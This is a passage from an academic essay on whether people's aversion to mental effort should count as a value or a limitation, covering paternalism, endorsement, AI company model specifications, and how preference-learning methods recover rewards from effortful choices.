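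The scope of the idea is less clear. Kant's examples include everyday matters such as diet, but Mill is mainly concerned with a person's plan of life. He also says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before us. A follower of Mill could insist that people think for themselves about their work or their religion and still let a machine handle their insurance. Even then, choosing a good adviser takes judgement. Neither Kant nor Mill wants to force anyone to think. Kant asks for the freedom to reason in public, and Mill asks for the freedom to live in different ways.

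### Whether there is a preference beneath the shortcut

The argument from considered choices rests on the assumption that more thought would bring the woman closer to something she already wants. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this assumption in welfare economics, the branch of economics that assesses how well off people are. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who take this approach describe the shell in detail, including its quirks of attention and appetite, but they assume the inner agent is rational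 without explaining how it thinks.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median price of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Having just been given the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so something looks irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, office workers chose snacks for the following week. They picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungry, than after lunch. Hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack is the right choice.

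The same difficulty arises if we ask what the woman would choose if she thought longer. She may settle on the cheap plan if she spends an evening thinking mostly about premiums, or on the broad one if she spends it remembering how hard it was to find a doctor she likes. She could also change her mind after the first hour and again after the third. In the stock problem, more evidence brings a person closer to the truth because the stock has a real probability of rising. There may be no such fact about how much she values keeping her doctor, in which case more thinking can't uncover it.

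Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. Energy companies often sell the same product under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake, since we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same energy. So is staying with a health plan that is worse than another in every respect. But this objective ranking covers only the tariffs or plans, and leaves open whether finding the cheapest tariff would have been worth an evening of the customer's time.

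Hausman replied that we can talk about what a person would prefer if she were rational without supposing that a rational agent lives inside her. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it and regrets each one, we can conclude that she would rationally prefer fruit to cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, but they stand by their objection.

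*The econ within or the econ above* develops a reply of this kind using structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes met the requirements of rationality, and no hidden mechanism has to produce them.

This avoids the inner agent, but it is of limited help with effort aversion. Suppose the woman intends to have the best plan available and believes that she can get it only by comparing plans, which is up to her. If she still doesn't intend to compare them, her attitudes clash. She can remove the clash by deciding to compare the plans or by deciding that a decent plan will do. Either decision would satisfy the requirement that her attitudes fit together, so that requirement can't show that her reluctance to think is what should change.

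### Starting from desires

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts much of the criticism but wants to keep the ideal of measuring a person's welfare by her own view of what is good for her. She argues that hidden preferences are a poor way to do this. If they are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is often implausible. If they are only what a person would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything publicly known, she would no longer want to read and learn, but that would not show whether learning is in her interest as she is.

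Her example is awkward for the view that dislike of thinking is a limitation. A woman with unlimited powers of thought would compare all forty plans in a moment and take the best one. Her choice would show which plan is best, but it is a poor guide to whether the real woman should give up an evening to find it, because the imagined woman wouldn't have to.

Thoma's solution is to start from what she calls direct desires, which concern a person's ends and the features of her options that she cares about. People form preferences between particular options by reasoning from these desires, often only when they have to choose, and the reasoning can go wrong. An option is better for a person if it satisfies her direct desires better overall, whether or not she has worked this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that people evaluate options by several values, weigh those values against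 each other where they can, and then decide. If the woman has never opened the tables, she hasn't yet weighed her doctor against the premium. A defender of the limitation reading can say that her shortcut left this weighing undone, without claiming that she already had a finished ranking.

Thoma defends a method for measuring welfare in practice, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that are clearly mistakes. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen something else. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice changes with the circumstances, the method ranks neither option above the other. Thoma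 thinks this may be because the person's desires aren't precise enough to rank them.

This method gives a clear answer in some cases. If the woman stays because she believes her old plan still covers her doctor, even though she has read a letter stating that it doesn't, the economist can disregard her choice. If she knows the new plan would probably be better but can't bring herself to read the tables, she hasn't misunderstood anything, and the economist should defer to her. Many cases fall between these two because the information she needs is in tables she hasn't read. Many effort-averse choices are mistakes if that information counts as available to her, but few are if only what she has taken in counts. The economist therefore has to decide how much thinking we can expect of her before judging whether her avoidance of thinking led to a mistake.

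It also depends on whether the wish to avoid mental effort is itself a direct desire. Wanting to avoid pain seems to be one, and someone who finds the tables miserable may want to avoid them in the same way. The effort would then matter to her welfare, as the value reading claims. If she avoids them only because she wrongly expects to understand nothing, she is making a mistake about means. Thoma gives the limitation reading a standard that doesn't depend on an inner rational agent, but by that standard a person's dislike of thinking can be either a direct desire or a mistake about means.

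The method also supports fewer conclusions than many defenders of the limitation reading would like. Suppose the woman keeps her old plan when the comparison runs to thirty pages and switches when an assistant reduces it to one. Unless one of those choices rests on a misunderstanding, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine which plan is better for her, so it cannot establish that the one-page version brought out what she really wanted.

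Sugden proposes that we stop ranking options by a person's interests and count any addition to her options as a gain. This avoids having to find her true preferences, but it is a rather poor fit for people who dislike thinking. It would make a list of twelve plans better for the woman than a list of two of them, even if she would pay to have the shorter one.

Thoma concedes that her approach still permits some paternalism. It allows others to overrule a person's judgement about how to reach her ends if there is good evidence that she has reasoned badly and it is clear how to correct the error. Thoma doubts that every liberal should accept this. If we are happy to defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, she asks, why not also defer to those who are wrong about how to get what they want?

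## Paternalism and the view that the person's own endorsement decides

Thoma's question about deference belongs to the debate about paternalism, because either reading of effort aversion can lead to it. An assistant that makes the woman compare insurance plans for her own good may be paternalistic, and so may one that quietly shortens her list to spare her the trouble. One way to avoid paternalism is to let the woman's own view of her reluctance decide how much it counts.

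### Interfering with ends and with means

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests or values. She doesn't have to object to the interference or even know about it. Dworkin's examples include both laws and private acts, such as a doctor's lie to a patient, so a company's assistant can meet these conditions as easily as a government can.

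If the assistant only tells the woman that another plan would be worth $300 a year more to her, it interferes with nothing. If it refuses to renew her old plan until she has compared all twelve, it overrides her decision about how to spend her evening. Removing ten plans from the list without telling her is also interference, because Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of it. If she had asked for a short list, the removal would not be paternalistic.

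Interference is the hardest of the three conditions to define. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that his daughter can manage money, so he leaves her share to another child to use in her best interests. The father means to protect her, but she had no legal claim to the money, so he doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty. An assistant that declines to compare the plans, in the hope that the woman will do it herself, is in a similar position. If the help is free, she has lost nothing she was entitled to. If she pays for an assistant that does what she asks, she has better grounds for complaint. The wider definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers interference with a person's decision-making and includes acts that are merely indifferent to her values or preferences. It could therefore apply to an assistant that steers the woman towards one of the plans by the order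 in which it lists them.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which interferes with their ends. Making a driver wear a seat belt is weakly paternalistic if he cares more about safety than convenience, since driving without one defeats his purpose. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is strongly paternalistic if he really prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

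Many people who reject strong paternalism accept the weak kind, so it matters which kind the woman would face. Making her compare plans is strong paternalism, like making the motorcyclist wear a helmet, if avoiding hard thought is one of her ends, but weak paternalism, like requiring a seat belt, if avoiding it is only a poor way of getting good insurance. The two readings disagree about whether it is one of her ends. A designer who considers dislike of thinking a limitation will sincerely describe his assistant as helping her reach her own goals, and one who considers it a value will describe the same assistant as imposing a goal on her. We have to choose between the readings before we can tell whether the charge of strong paternalism is fair, so we can't use that charge to choose between them.

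Dworkin explains soft paternalism with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, he may. A soft paternalist could likewise tell the woman about the $300 in one sentence, which would take her a few seconds to read. If she still stays, it isn't because she doesn't know about the money, but it remains unclear whether she has better things to do or can't face the tables.

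### Forcing people to choose

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that requiring people to choose for themselves is often paternalistic, even though nobody else decides for them. Many people would rather not make choices about their health or retirement plans. They want an institution they trust to do it, and may be willing to pay a considerable amount for this. An employer who insists that they choose anyway, in the belief that choosing will be good for them, overrides their decision not to choose. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. Sunstein (2016), in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy*, adds that nanny states forbid people to choose and also forbid them to leave the choice to others.

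If the employer makes staff choose because it doesn't know which plan suits whom, it isn't acting for their good against their wishes, so Dworkin's third condition isn't met. The same is true of an assistant that asks the woman which doctors she wants to keep, since it asks because it needs the answer, and her effort is a side effect.

It also matters whether people can decline to choose. Under active choice, a person must choose because no acceptable default exists. Sunstein considers this nonlibertarian paternalism when an institution imposes it on people for their own good. If people can ask for a default instead, he considers it libertarian paternalism, which tries to make people better off by their own standards without removing any options. He calls this milder version "simplified active choosing" in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* and finds it appealing in many contexts.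 An assistant could offer it by asking the woman whether she wants to compare plans this year or leave things as they are.

According to Sunstein, whether to require an active choice or set a default depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. For the woman, the burden of deciding depends on the normative share, π, which Sunstein's framework doesn't provide. He relies instead on a working presumption that people's own judgements deserve respect, including the judgement that they would rather not choose. He allows exceptions where people lack important information or where a bias, such as neglect of the future, causes the decision. He also thinks the case for active choice is stronger where people need to learn, or to develop their own preferences and values.

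These exceptions cover many of the disputed cases. If only present bias keeps the woman in her old plan, she falls under an exception, yet she behaves just like someone who falls under the presumption. Sunstein does settle who has to produce evidence. An assistant needs a reason to think something has gone wrong before it presses her, and the fact that she has stayed in the plan isn't enough.

Sunstein's evidence also suggests that people don't want to hand over every choice. He asked people about predictive shopping, in which a seller uses data on their earlier purchases to choose goods and send them without an order. Most preferred to choose for themselves. They may have distrusted a seller who profits from each sale, and they might be more willing to let an assistant that works for them choose. Still, someone who wants help with her pension may not want the same help choosing books.

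### Letting the person's own view decide

On the endorsement view, effort aversion counts as a value if the person would endorse it on reflection and as a limitation if she would not. The idea goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may want a drug equally strongly, but one is content to want it while the other wishes he didn't. They have the same first-order desire, for the drug, but different second-order desires, about which desires they want to act on. Frankfurt thinks that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, the force that moves him is in a sense not his own.

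Dislike of thinking can divide people in the same way. Suppose a man has never compared phone tariffs, and a friend tells him that he overpays by about $8 a month. He considers this and says he would rather lose the money than keep track of tariffs, and a year later he still thinks so. Suppose also that a woman of forty-five became an accountant because a firm recruited at her university. Whenever she wondered whether the work suited her, she found the question tiring and put it off, and she now regrets never having thought it through. Both avoided hard thinking because they disliked it. On the endorsement view, an assistant should leave his tariffs alone but help her think about whether the work suits her.

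The accountant's regret isn't conclusive by itself. If she is only sorry that the career turned out badly, she is like a gambler who regrets a sensible bet because it lost. Her regret matters if she would still feel it had accountancy turned out well, because she minds having drifted into it. Also, at twenty-two she might have said sincerely that she was happy not to think about it, and an assistant advising her then would have had only that answer.

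The endorsement view appeals to people worried about paternalism because it doesn't require a designer to decide for everyone whether thinking is worth the trouble. It can also apply to the assistant's own methods. Dworkin considers the claim that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, on learning of its influence, she would reject it and it would stop working. An assistant could meet this standard by telling the woman that it put two plans first to save her effort, and seeing whether she objects. Disclosure may not make a nudge much less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people were told that someone had chosen it because defaults are usually effective.

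However, whether a person endorses an aversion to thinking does not determine how much the thinking hurts. Frankfurt's unwilling addict suffers as much in withdrawal as the willing one. The accountant may find an afternoon of questions about her career exhausting, and so have a π above 0, even though she disowns her aversion and wishes she had spent such an afternoon years ago. The man with the phone endorses his habit, but comparing tariffs might take him ten minutes and cause him no strain, in which case his π is close to 0.

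The value and limitation readings disagree about whether effort lowers a person's welfare, while on the endorsement view, her own endorsement determines whether her reluctance should guide what the assistant does. An assistant following this view would help the accountant think about her career while making the thinking as painless as possible, and it would leave the man's tariffs alone even if it were sure he would be better off switching. Someone who cares only about welfare will find the second result hard to accept.

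### What AI companies have published

Anthropic comes close to the endorsement view in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it uses in training them. The document treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document makes exceptions if the person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in her interest. The second exception goes further than endorsement, because it allows the model to act on its own estimate of what is good for her.

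OpenAI (2025) puts more weight on what users ask for. Its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks instructions by authority. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI places as many of its instructions as possible at the lowest level, where a user's request, or even the context, can override them. The assistant may push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it must respect her final decision. It should consider her long-term goals without pursuing them on its own initiative. For instance, it can advise her about a difficult situation with a colleague but must never message the colleague unprompted to sort things out.

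On mental effort in particular, OpenAI comes closest to treating the aversion as a value to respect. It warns that trivial questions may waste the user's "time and cognitive resources", and suggests stating an assumption that she can correct. If she asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if she meant another Rochester, rather than ask which city she means. OpenAI does tell the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation and the pursuit of truth. This is a mild guess about what people would endorse, and it never overrides an instruction.

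OpenAI treats large personal decisions differently. In one example, a user wonders whether a relationship is over. OpenAI approves of a reply that helps the user think back to when their feelings changed, and rejects one that says it is time to move on. It says the first reply supports the user's autonomy in making big life decisions. This fits the aim in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". The user may well have wanted a verdict, in which case the assistant leaves them with some of the thinking they hoped to avoid.

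The Model Spec also discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant, under an October 2025 update described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI put this rule at the highest level of authority, so a user can't turn it off by endorsing her own emotional reliance. The main changes that OpenAI listed for an August 2026 update don't concern this rule.

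In a study mode, an AI assistant asks guiding questions and gives hints instead of simply handing over a solution. Users can turn it on when they want to learn and leave it off when they just want an answer. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic made a similar learning mode available to all Claude users the following month.

Letting people choose for themselves works well when they know what they want and keep wanting it. But a student may want to learn algebra on Monday and want only the answers on Thursday night. ChatGPT users can turn study mode off in the middle of a conversation, so their latest choice decides whether it stays on. Under OpenAI's general rules, a user's later instruction also replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If the student asked on Monday never to see full solutions, her request for one on Thursday would override that. A drug dealer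 following the same rule would sell to Frankfurt's unwilling addict whenever he asked, even though the addict wants to resist his craving.

A school can avoid the problem by removing the switch. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give a ninth-grade student hints but never the full solution. If the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Here somebody else has decided that the student should think. Dworkin notes that Mill put the burden of proof on opponents of paternalism when it concerns a child, but on its supporters when it concerns an adult of sound mind. The same tutor would be harder to defend for an adult who hadn't asked for the restriction.

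### Asking takes thought too

To apply the endorsement view, an assistant has to find out what the person would endorse, and asking her imposes some of the effort she wants to avoid. To give a useful answer, the woman with the insurance plan must consider how much she minds spending an evening on the tables, what else she would do with the time, and whether she would probably regret leaving things as they are. She may say she is happy with her habits just to end the conversation quickly, in which case her answer would come from the same aversion she was asked to judge.

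Suppose the assistant should count her reluctance at the full $400 if she endorses it, and at nothing if she doesn't. Pressing her to compare plans and switch then leaves her $100 worse off in the first case and $300 better off in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, pressing her has an expected gain of $100. Asking first, and pressing her only if she doesn't endorse her reluctance, has an expected gain of $150. The question is therefore worth $50 before subtracting the effort of answering it, and whether to count that effort is the original question again.

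Now suppose she acts as if answering the question properly would cost her $80. If the assistant counts this effort in full, it shouldn't ask. If it counts the effort only where she endorses her reluctance, the expected cost is $40, and it should ask. The assistant can't decide whether to ask until it has decided how to count the effort of answering, which is what it wanted to learn from her.

Frankfurt's theory faces a regress, because people can have desires about their desires, desires about those, and so on without end. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that adding levels doesn't explain why any of them should represent what the person really wants, since a desire about a desire is still only a desire. For example, someone may wish he enjoyed reading the small print only because his father always read it, and it is hard to see why this wish should outrank his wish for a quiet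 evening.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt replied by comparing reflection to checking a sum. A person who has added up some figures can keep checking the result, but she can stop without being arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would agree. She can also reasonably stop when reducing the remaining risk of error is not worth the effort of another check. Confidence may be enough for the man with the phone tariffs, who has an easy question and a settled answer. The appeal to effort is less helpful in harder cases, because it treats the effort of thinking as a good reason to stop, which someone who holds the limitation reading would not grant.

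An assistant could predict the woman's answer instead of asking her. It might notice that she once enrolled on a budgeting course, or that she complained last year about not looking at the plans sooner. Such evidence is useful and takes no effort from her. But people also pay for gym memberships they never use, and an observer could take either the membership or the absence as a sign of what they would endorse. The assistant has to decide which counts for more, and also what sort of reflection it is predicting. She might say one thing after an hour alone and another after talking to a friend who had just received a large medical bill.

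Acting on such a prediction is close to what Riccardo Rebonato, whom Dworkin quotes, calls libertarian paternalism. He defines this as using a person's biases to steer her, in an easily reversible way, towards the choices she would make under idealised conditions. An assistant that predicts the woman's considered view and sets her default accordingly would fit this definition quite well. It may correctly predict that she would consent, but she still has not consented.

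The assistant still has to use its judgement if it asks her directly, because it chooses how to word the question. Dworkin describes a well-known finding that people are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. An assistant could ask the woman whether she would like to spend an evening comparing plans, or whether she is happy to go on losing $300 a year. Both questions are about the same decision, and she might well answer no to both.

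### Ways of asking less often

A defender of the endorsement view can reply that nobody needs to ask the woman every year. She could give a standing instruction, such as to renew her insurance without comment unless she could gain more than $1,000 by switching. If her answer held for ten renewals, the question would be worth $500 instead of $50, which easily justifies $80 worth of thought on either way of counting it. She could also give the instruction months before a renewal, when present bias has less influence on her.

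The rules that OpenAI sets for longer tasks work in a similar way. The user and the assistant agree on what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, the assistant summarises its plan for a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget, and asks for approval once before booking everything. It may not go beyond what they agreed, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Each agreement also expires after a set time, which protects the user from an instruction she no longer endorses but means the assistant has to ask her again.

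Standing instructions are less useful when something happens that the person didn't foresee. Suppose the woman was thinking about premiums when she set her threshold, and then her doctor leaves the network. The assistant has to guess whether she would want to hear about it. This is much easier than predicting her whole attitude to thinking. If the assistant is unsure, it should mention the change in a sentence rather than let her find out at her next appointment.

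Alternatively, the assistant could ask once about each area of her life. She might want to think hard about her work and not at all about insurance or phones. This suits the endorsement view, because people often approve of their reluctance in one area and regret it in another. But the boundaries between areas are hard to draw. Choosing health insurance is partly shopping and partly deciding who will look after her when she is ill. If she tells the assistant to handle anything involving money, she may not be thinking of a job offer with lower pay. Narrower areas would avoid these misunderstandings but require more questions, and OpenAI warns that people who must confirm too many trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. Their agreement would then reveal little about what they endorse.

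The remaining suggestion is to ask only when the stakes are high, but in the insurance example a larger gain can make the question pointless. If switching were worth $3,000 and comparing plans still cost at most $400, she would be better off switching whether or not the effort counted. By her own threshold, she would act once the assistant told her about the gain. Her view of her reluctance matters most when the gain and the burden of thinking are both large. With a gain of $3,000 and an as-if cost of $4,000, the question would be worth $500 instead of $50.

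Choosing a career is that kind of decision, so it seems a good place for an assistant to ask. But the accountant never faced a single large decision. She went to an interview, accepted an offer, and then stayed for more than twenty years, one year at a time. An assistant that waited for a high-stakes decision might never have asked her anything. To help her, it would have had to notice the pattern and judge that it mattered, without her asking it to.

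## How each answer changes the reward an AI recovers

An assistant acts on whatever its preference learner infers that a person wants. Three learners could be trained on the same woman's insurance records and give the assistant three different objectives, and only one of the differences between them would affect how well they predict her choices.

### Three learners and one insurance plan

Suppose that in most of the years on record, the woman's old plan renews automatically. She keeps it at today's prices, and would switch only if the new plan became more than $100 cheaper. In one earlier year, her employer changed insurers, so there was no default and everyone had to choose. Her choices that year imply that, at today's prices, the new plan is worth $300 more to her than the old one.

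A learner whose model leaves out mental effort infers from her renewals that the old plan is worth $100 more to her than the new one, because it would take a further $100 discount to make her switch. Her choice in the year without a default contradicts this, so the learner has to attribute that choice to noise or a change in her tastes.

The other two learners include an as-if cost for leaving the default. That cost couldn't affect her choice in the year she had no default, so the $300 from that year stands. At renewals she switches when the gain passes $400, and the extra $100 is the cost. Both learners recover these same two numbers but give the assistant different objectives. The cost-keeping learner subtracts the full cost of thinking from the worth of the plan, as the value reading requires, while the cost-dropping learner counts only the worth of the plan, as the limitation reading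 requires.

All three predict that at renewal she will keep her current plan at today's prices and switch if the new plan becomes $150 cheaper. But if her employer changes insurers again, the no-cost learner predicts she will choose the old plan, while the other two predict she will choose the new one.

Now suppose an assistant can read the tables, check that the new plan covers her doctor and fill in the forms. She only has to answer one question, which she treats as $20 worth of trouble. A clumsier assistant would need to question her for an evening, which she treats as $350 worth of trouble.

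| | No-cost learner | Cost-keeping learner | Cost-dropping learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan compared with old | $100 worse | $300 better | $300 better |
| Predicted answer to the $20 offer | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Score for switching her at $20 of effort | −$100 | +$280 | +$300 |
| Predicted answer to the $350 offer | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Score for switching her at $350 of effort | −$100 | −$50 | +$300 |

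With the better assistant, the two learners that separate out the cost lead to the same action. The no-cost learner has the assistant renew the old plan every year without mentioning the alternative. If the employer made the new plan the default, this assistant would move her back to the old one for a supposed gain of $100.

With the clumsier assistant, both learners predict that she will refuse. The learner that treats her aversion to effort as a value rates her refusal as sensible. The one that treats it as a limitation rates her refusal as a $300 loss, which gives the assistant a reason to keep pressing her.

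These predictions assume that the assistant's help removes most of the $400. The learner can infer only that total from her renewals, not what makes it up. It may include the effort of reading and filling out forms, but it may also include her dread of picking the wrong plan, which a good summary might hardly reduce. The learner can test this by having the assistant offer her a one-page comparison and seeing whether she switches.

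### Thinking as a limit

Some methods treat the obstacle as a limit on how much a person thinks. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that a person has a budget of mental steps for each decision. She reasons until the budget runs out and acts on the best answer she has by then. The learner sees only her actions, and has to infer both her reward function R and the budgets she tends to have. The probability that she takes action a in situation s is

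P(a | s) = Σ p(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

where b is a budget, p(b) is how often she has that budget, and the last term is the probability that b steps of reasoning about how to achieve R would lead her to a. The learner looks for the reward and the budgets that best explain her whole record.

Working through every possible budget separately would usually take too long, so Jacob and colleagues model people's reasoning with anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still return a rough answer. A single run of ten steps passes through the first nine, so it also gives the learner the answer for every smaller budget.

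Their illustration is a maze containing a blue star and an orange star. An agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even if that route is not longer. A Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because its probabilities depend on how good a route is and not on how hard it is to find. A limited planning budget can explain it, and in that case a hint at the start may be all the help the agent needs.

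Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes, a language game and chess. In the maze test, five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead headed for one of five exits with different rewards. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model and 16 per cent for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead.

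Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from mistakes in the recovered rewards. This is probably too strong, since the simulated agents chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have mispredicted some of their moves. But if this is mostly right, the method was better at learning how far ahead the agents looked than at learning what they wanted, which an assistant needs to know about people.

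The language game used an existing dataset of 46,994 rounds between human players. One player sees three colours and describes one of them, and the other has to pick it out. The budget is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will think. A speaker who doesn't consider the listener may call a purple patch "purple", while one who does may notice that "purple" also fits another patch and say "blue" instead.

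When Jacob and colleagues fitted separate budgets for players of different skill, their model identified the right colour 84.0 per cent of the time, and the Boltzmann version 83.9 per cent. When they fitted separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, their model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7 per cent against 83.5. The budgets were more informative than these scores, and suggested that the weakest players spoke literally, while stronger players sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret them.

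In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines before moving. The model predicted about 44.2 per cent of human moves. An existing method, which varies how far players rely on their first impressions, predicted between 43.6 and 43.8 per cent, and a model with no search predicted 42.1 per cent. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games.

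Only the maze test recovered the agents' rewards along with their budgets. In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, and they used about six million moves to learn how promising different positions were before estimating any budgets. The learner can't make a similar assumption about the woman, because how much she wants the new plan is part of what it has to find out.

The chess results also cast doubt on the word "budget". If people examine more positions against stronger opponents, they could have examined more against weaker ones. Part of the pattern may reflect the players' own skill, because they often face opponents of similar strength. Still, a budget that grows when there is more reason to think looks more like a decision about how much thinking is worthwhile than a limit.

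### Thinking as a price

In rational inattention, a theory developed by the economist Christopher Sims, people choose how much to think by weighing greater accuracy against the effort it takes. For example, a woman who doesn't know which of two plans suits her better first decides how closely to look at them, then picks the one that looks better. The agent in Ergin and Sarver's model chooses in the same two steps.

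*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains how to run this theory backwards from her choices, using a theorem by the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean. The observer needs to know how often each plan is the right one, and how often she picks each plan when it is right and when it is wrong. He needs this from at least two settings where the stakes differ but the cost of attention stays the same, because any cost of attention would fit her choices in a single setting. He doesn't need to know what she read or how carefully.

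Suppose a quick look gives her the right plan 60 per cent of the time, and a careful look 90 per cent. When the right plan is worth $100 more than the wrong one, she takes a quick look. When it is worth $1,000 more, she looks carefully. Her choices must then pass two tests:

- **No improving action switches.** Given how often each of her picks turns out to be right, she couldn't do better by always choosing the other plan instead. If plan A was wrong most of the times she picked it, for example, she should have picked plan B on those occasions.
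- **No improving attention cycles.** She couldn't get more value in total by exchanging her levels of attention between the two settings. At present she gets 0.6 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $960. If she looked carefully at the small choice and quickly at the large one, she would get 0.9 × $100 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $690.

The effort of attention doesn't appear in the second test, because she takes one quick look and one careful look either way. If she had looked carefully only at the small choice, no aversion to that effort, however strong, could explain her behaviour.

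Once her choices pass, the observer can put bounds on the cost. A careful look at the small choice would have gained her 0.3 × $100 = $30, and she didn't think it worthwhile, so it must cost at least $30 more than a quick one. She did look carefully at the large choice, which gained her $300, so a careful look can't cost more than $300 extra. Every figure between $30 and $300 fits her behaviour equally well, and the method returns the whole range.

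Observing her in more settings narrows the range. If she also looks carefully when $400 is at stake, the extra cost can't exceed $120. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about people who gather evidence piece by piece and decide when to stop. Their observer sees only the final choice, not the evidence or the time it took. In one application, they estimated a decision-maker's loss from each kind of error by choosing the values that passed the tests by the widest margin, with up to 95 per cent accuracy.

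The insurance example assumes that the observer already knows what the right plan is worth to her. A preference learner usually has to infer that as well, which makes the range much wider. If she valued everything twice as much and found thinking twice as burdensome, she would behave exactly as before. According to Krishnamurthy, when the observer knows neither how much she values the outcomes nor how burdensome she finds thinking, arbitrary combinations of the two can pass the tests. Even a person who cares about nothing and finds attention effortless would pass, since any choice is as good as any other to her. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring the data to pass by some minimum margin. This excludes the person who cares about nothing, but it doesn't distinguish a woman who cares a great deal and finds thinking burdensome from one who cares little and finds it easy.

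The need for repeated choices is another obstacle, because the woman renews her insurance once a year. Pooling many people is one way to get enough data. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) did so in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, using about 140,000 videos and over nine million users. They treated everyone who watched a given category of video, such as gaming or news, as a single decision-maker. The unknown fact was whether a video would be popular, defined as having more than 10,000 views after a day. The group's "action" was the number of comments the video had after two days, and whether likes outnumbered dislikes.

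They tested the 18 categories in pairs. Only the pairs drawn from a set of ten categories passed, and all of those did. These ten categories contained 90 per cent of the videos. They describe this as 56 per cent of categories, though only 45 of the 153 possible pairs passed. The other pairs failed by small amounts. The recovered utilities predicted commenting with 83 per cent accuracy.

These results allowed almost any cost of attention. When the researchers required the cost to follow Shannon's measure of information, as Sims did, only two categories passed. It is also unclear whose preferences they recovered. They concluded that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but popular videos have more viewers who could comment. In the same data, comments grew more slowly than views, so popular videos received fewer comments per view. A utility function can predict what a group of viewers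 does without describing what any of them wants or how much effort thinking takes them.

### Why a simple explanation isn't enough

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't solve the problem of inferring what people want. They divide a person into a reward function, which states what she wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and limits. A learner that sees only behaviour has to divide it between the two. Consider four explanations of why the woman switches plans only when the gain exceeds $400:

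- She wants the better plan, but acts as if leaving the default costs $400.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, which is to stay when the gain is below $400 and switch when it is above. She carries this out perfectly.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and always chooses the action she wants least.
- She wants nothing in particular, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.

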